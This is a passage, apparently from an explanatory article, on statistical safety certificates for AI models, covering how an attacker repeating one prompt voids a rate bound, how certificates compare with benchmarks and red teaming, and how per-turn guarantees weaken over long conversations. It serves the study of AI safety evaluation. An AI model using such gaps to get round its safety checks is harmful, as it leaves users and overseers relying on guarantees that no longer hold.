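c · q_max.

If q_max is 1% and c is 5, the rate stays below 5%. But if the certified distribution consists of a million equally likely prompts and an attacker always sends the same one, c is a million and the rule gives no useful limit.

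Singh (2026), in *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, describes the group's certificates as giving stronger guarantees about new inputs than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. The certificates do improve on a benchmark score when nobody has said what population the benchmark represents, but a benchmark drawn at random from a stated distribution would support the same interval as a certificate. Red teaming has a different purpose, which is to find the worst prompts, and a random sample will usually miss those.

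Long conversations weaken the bounds further. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guaranteed chance that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes tightening the bound by grouping conversation states into modes and treating turns within a mode separately from moves between modes.

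Users may also change their behaviour once a system is in service. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. A failure rate measured before that change might no longer hold.
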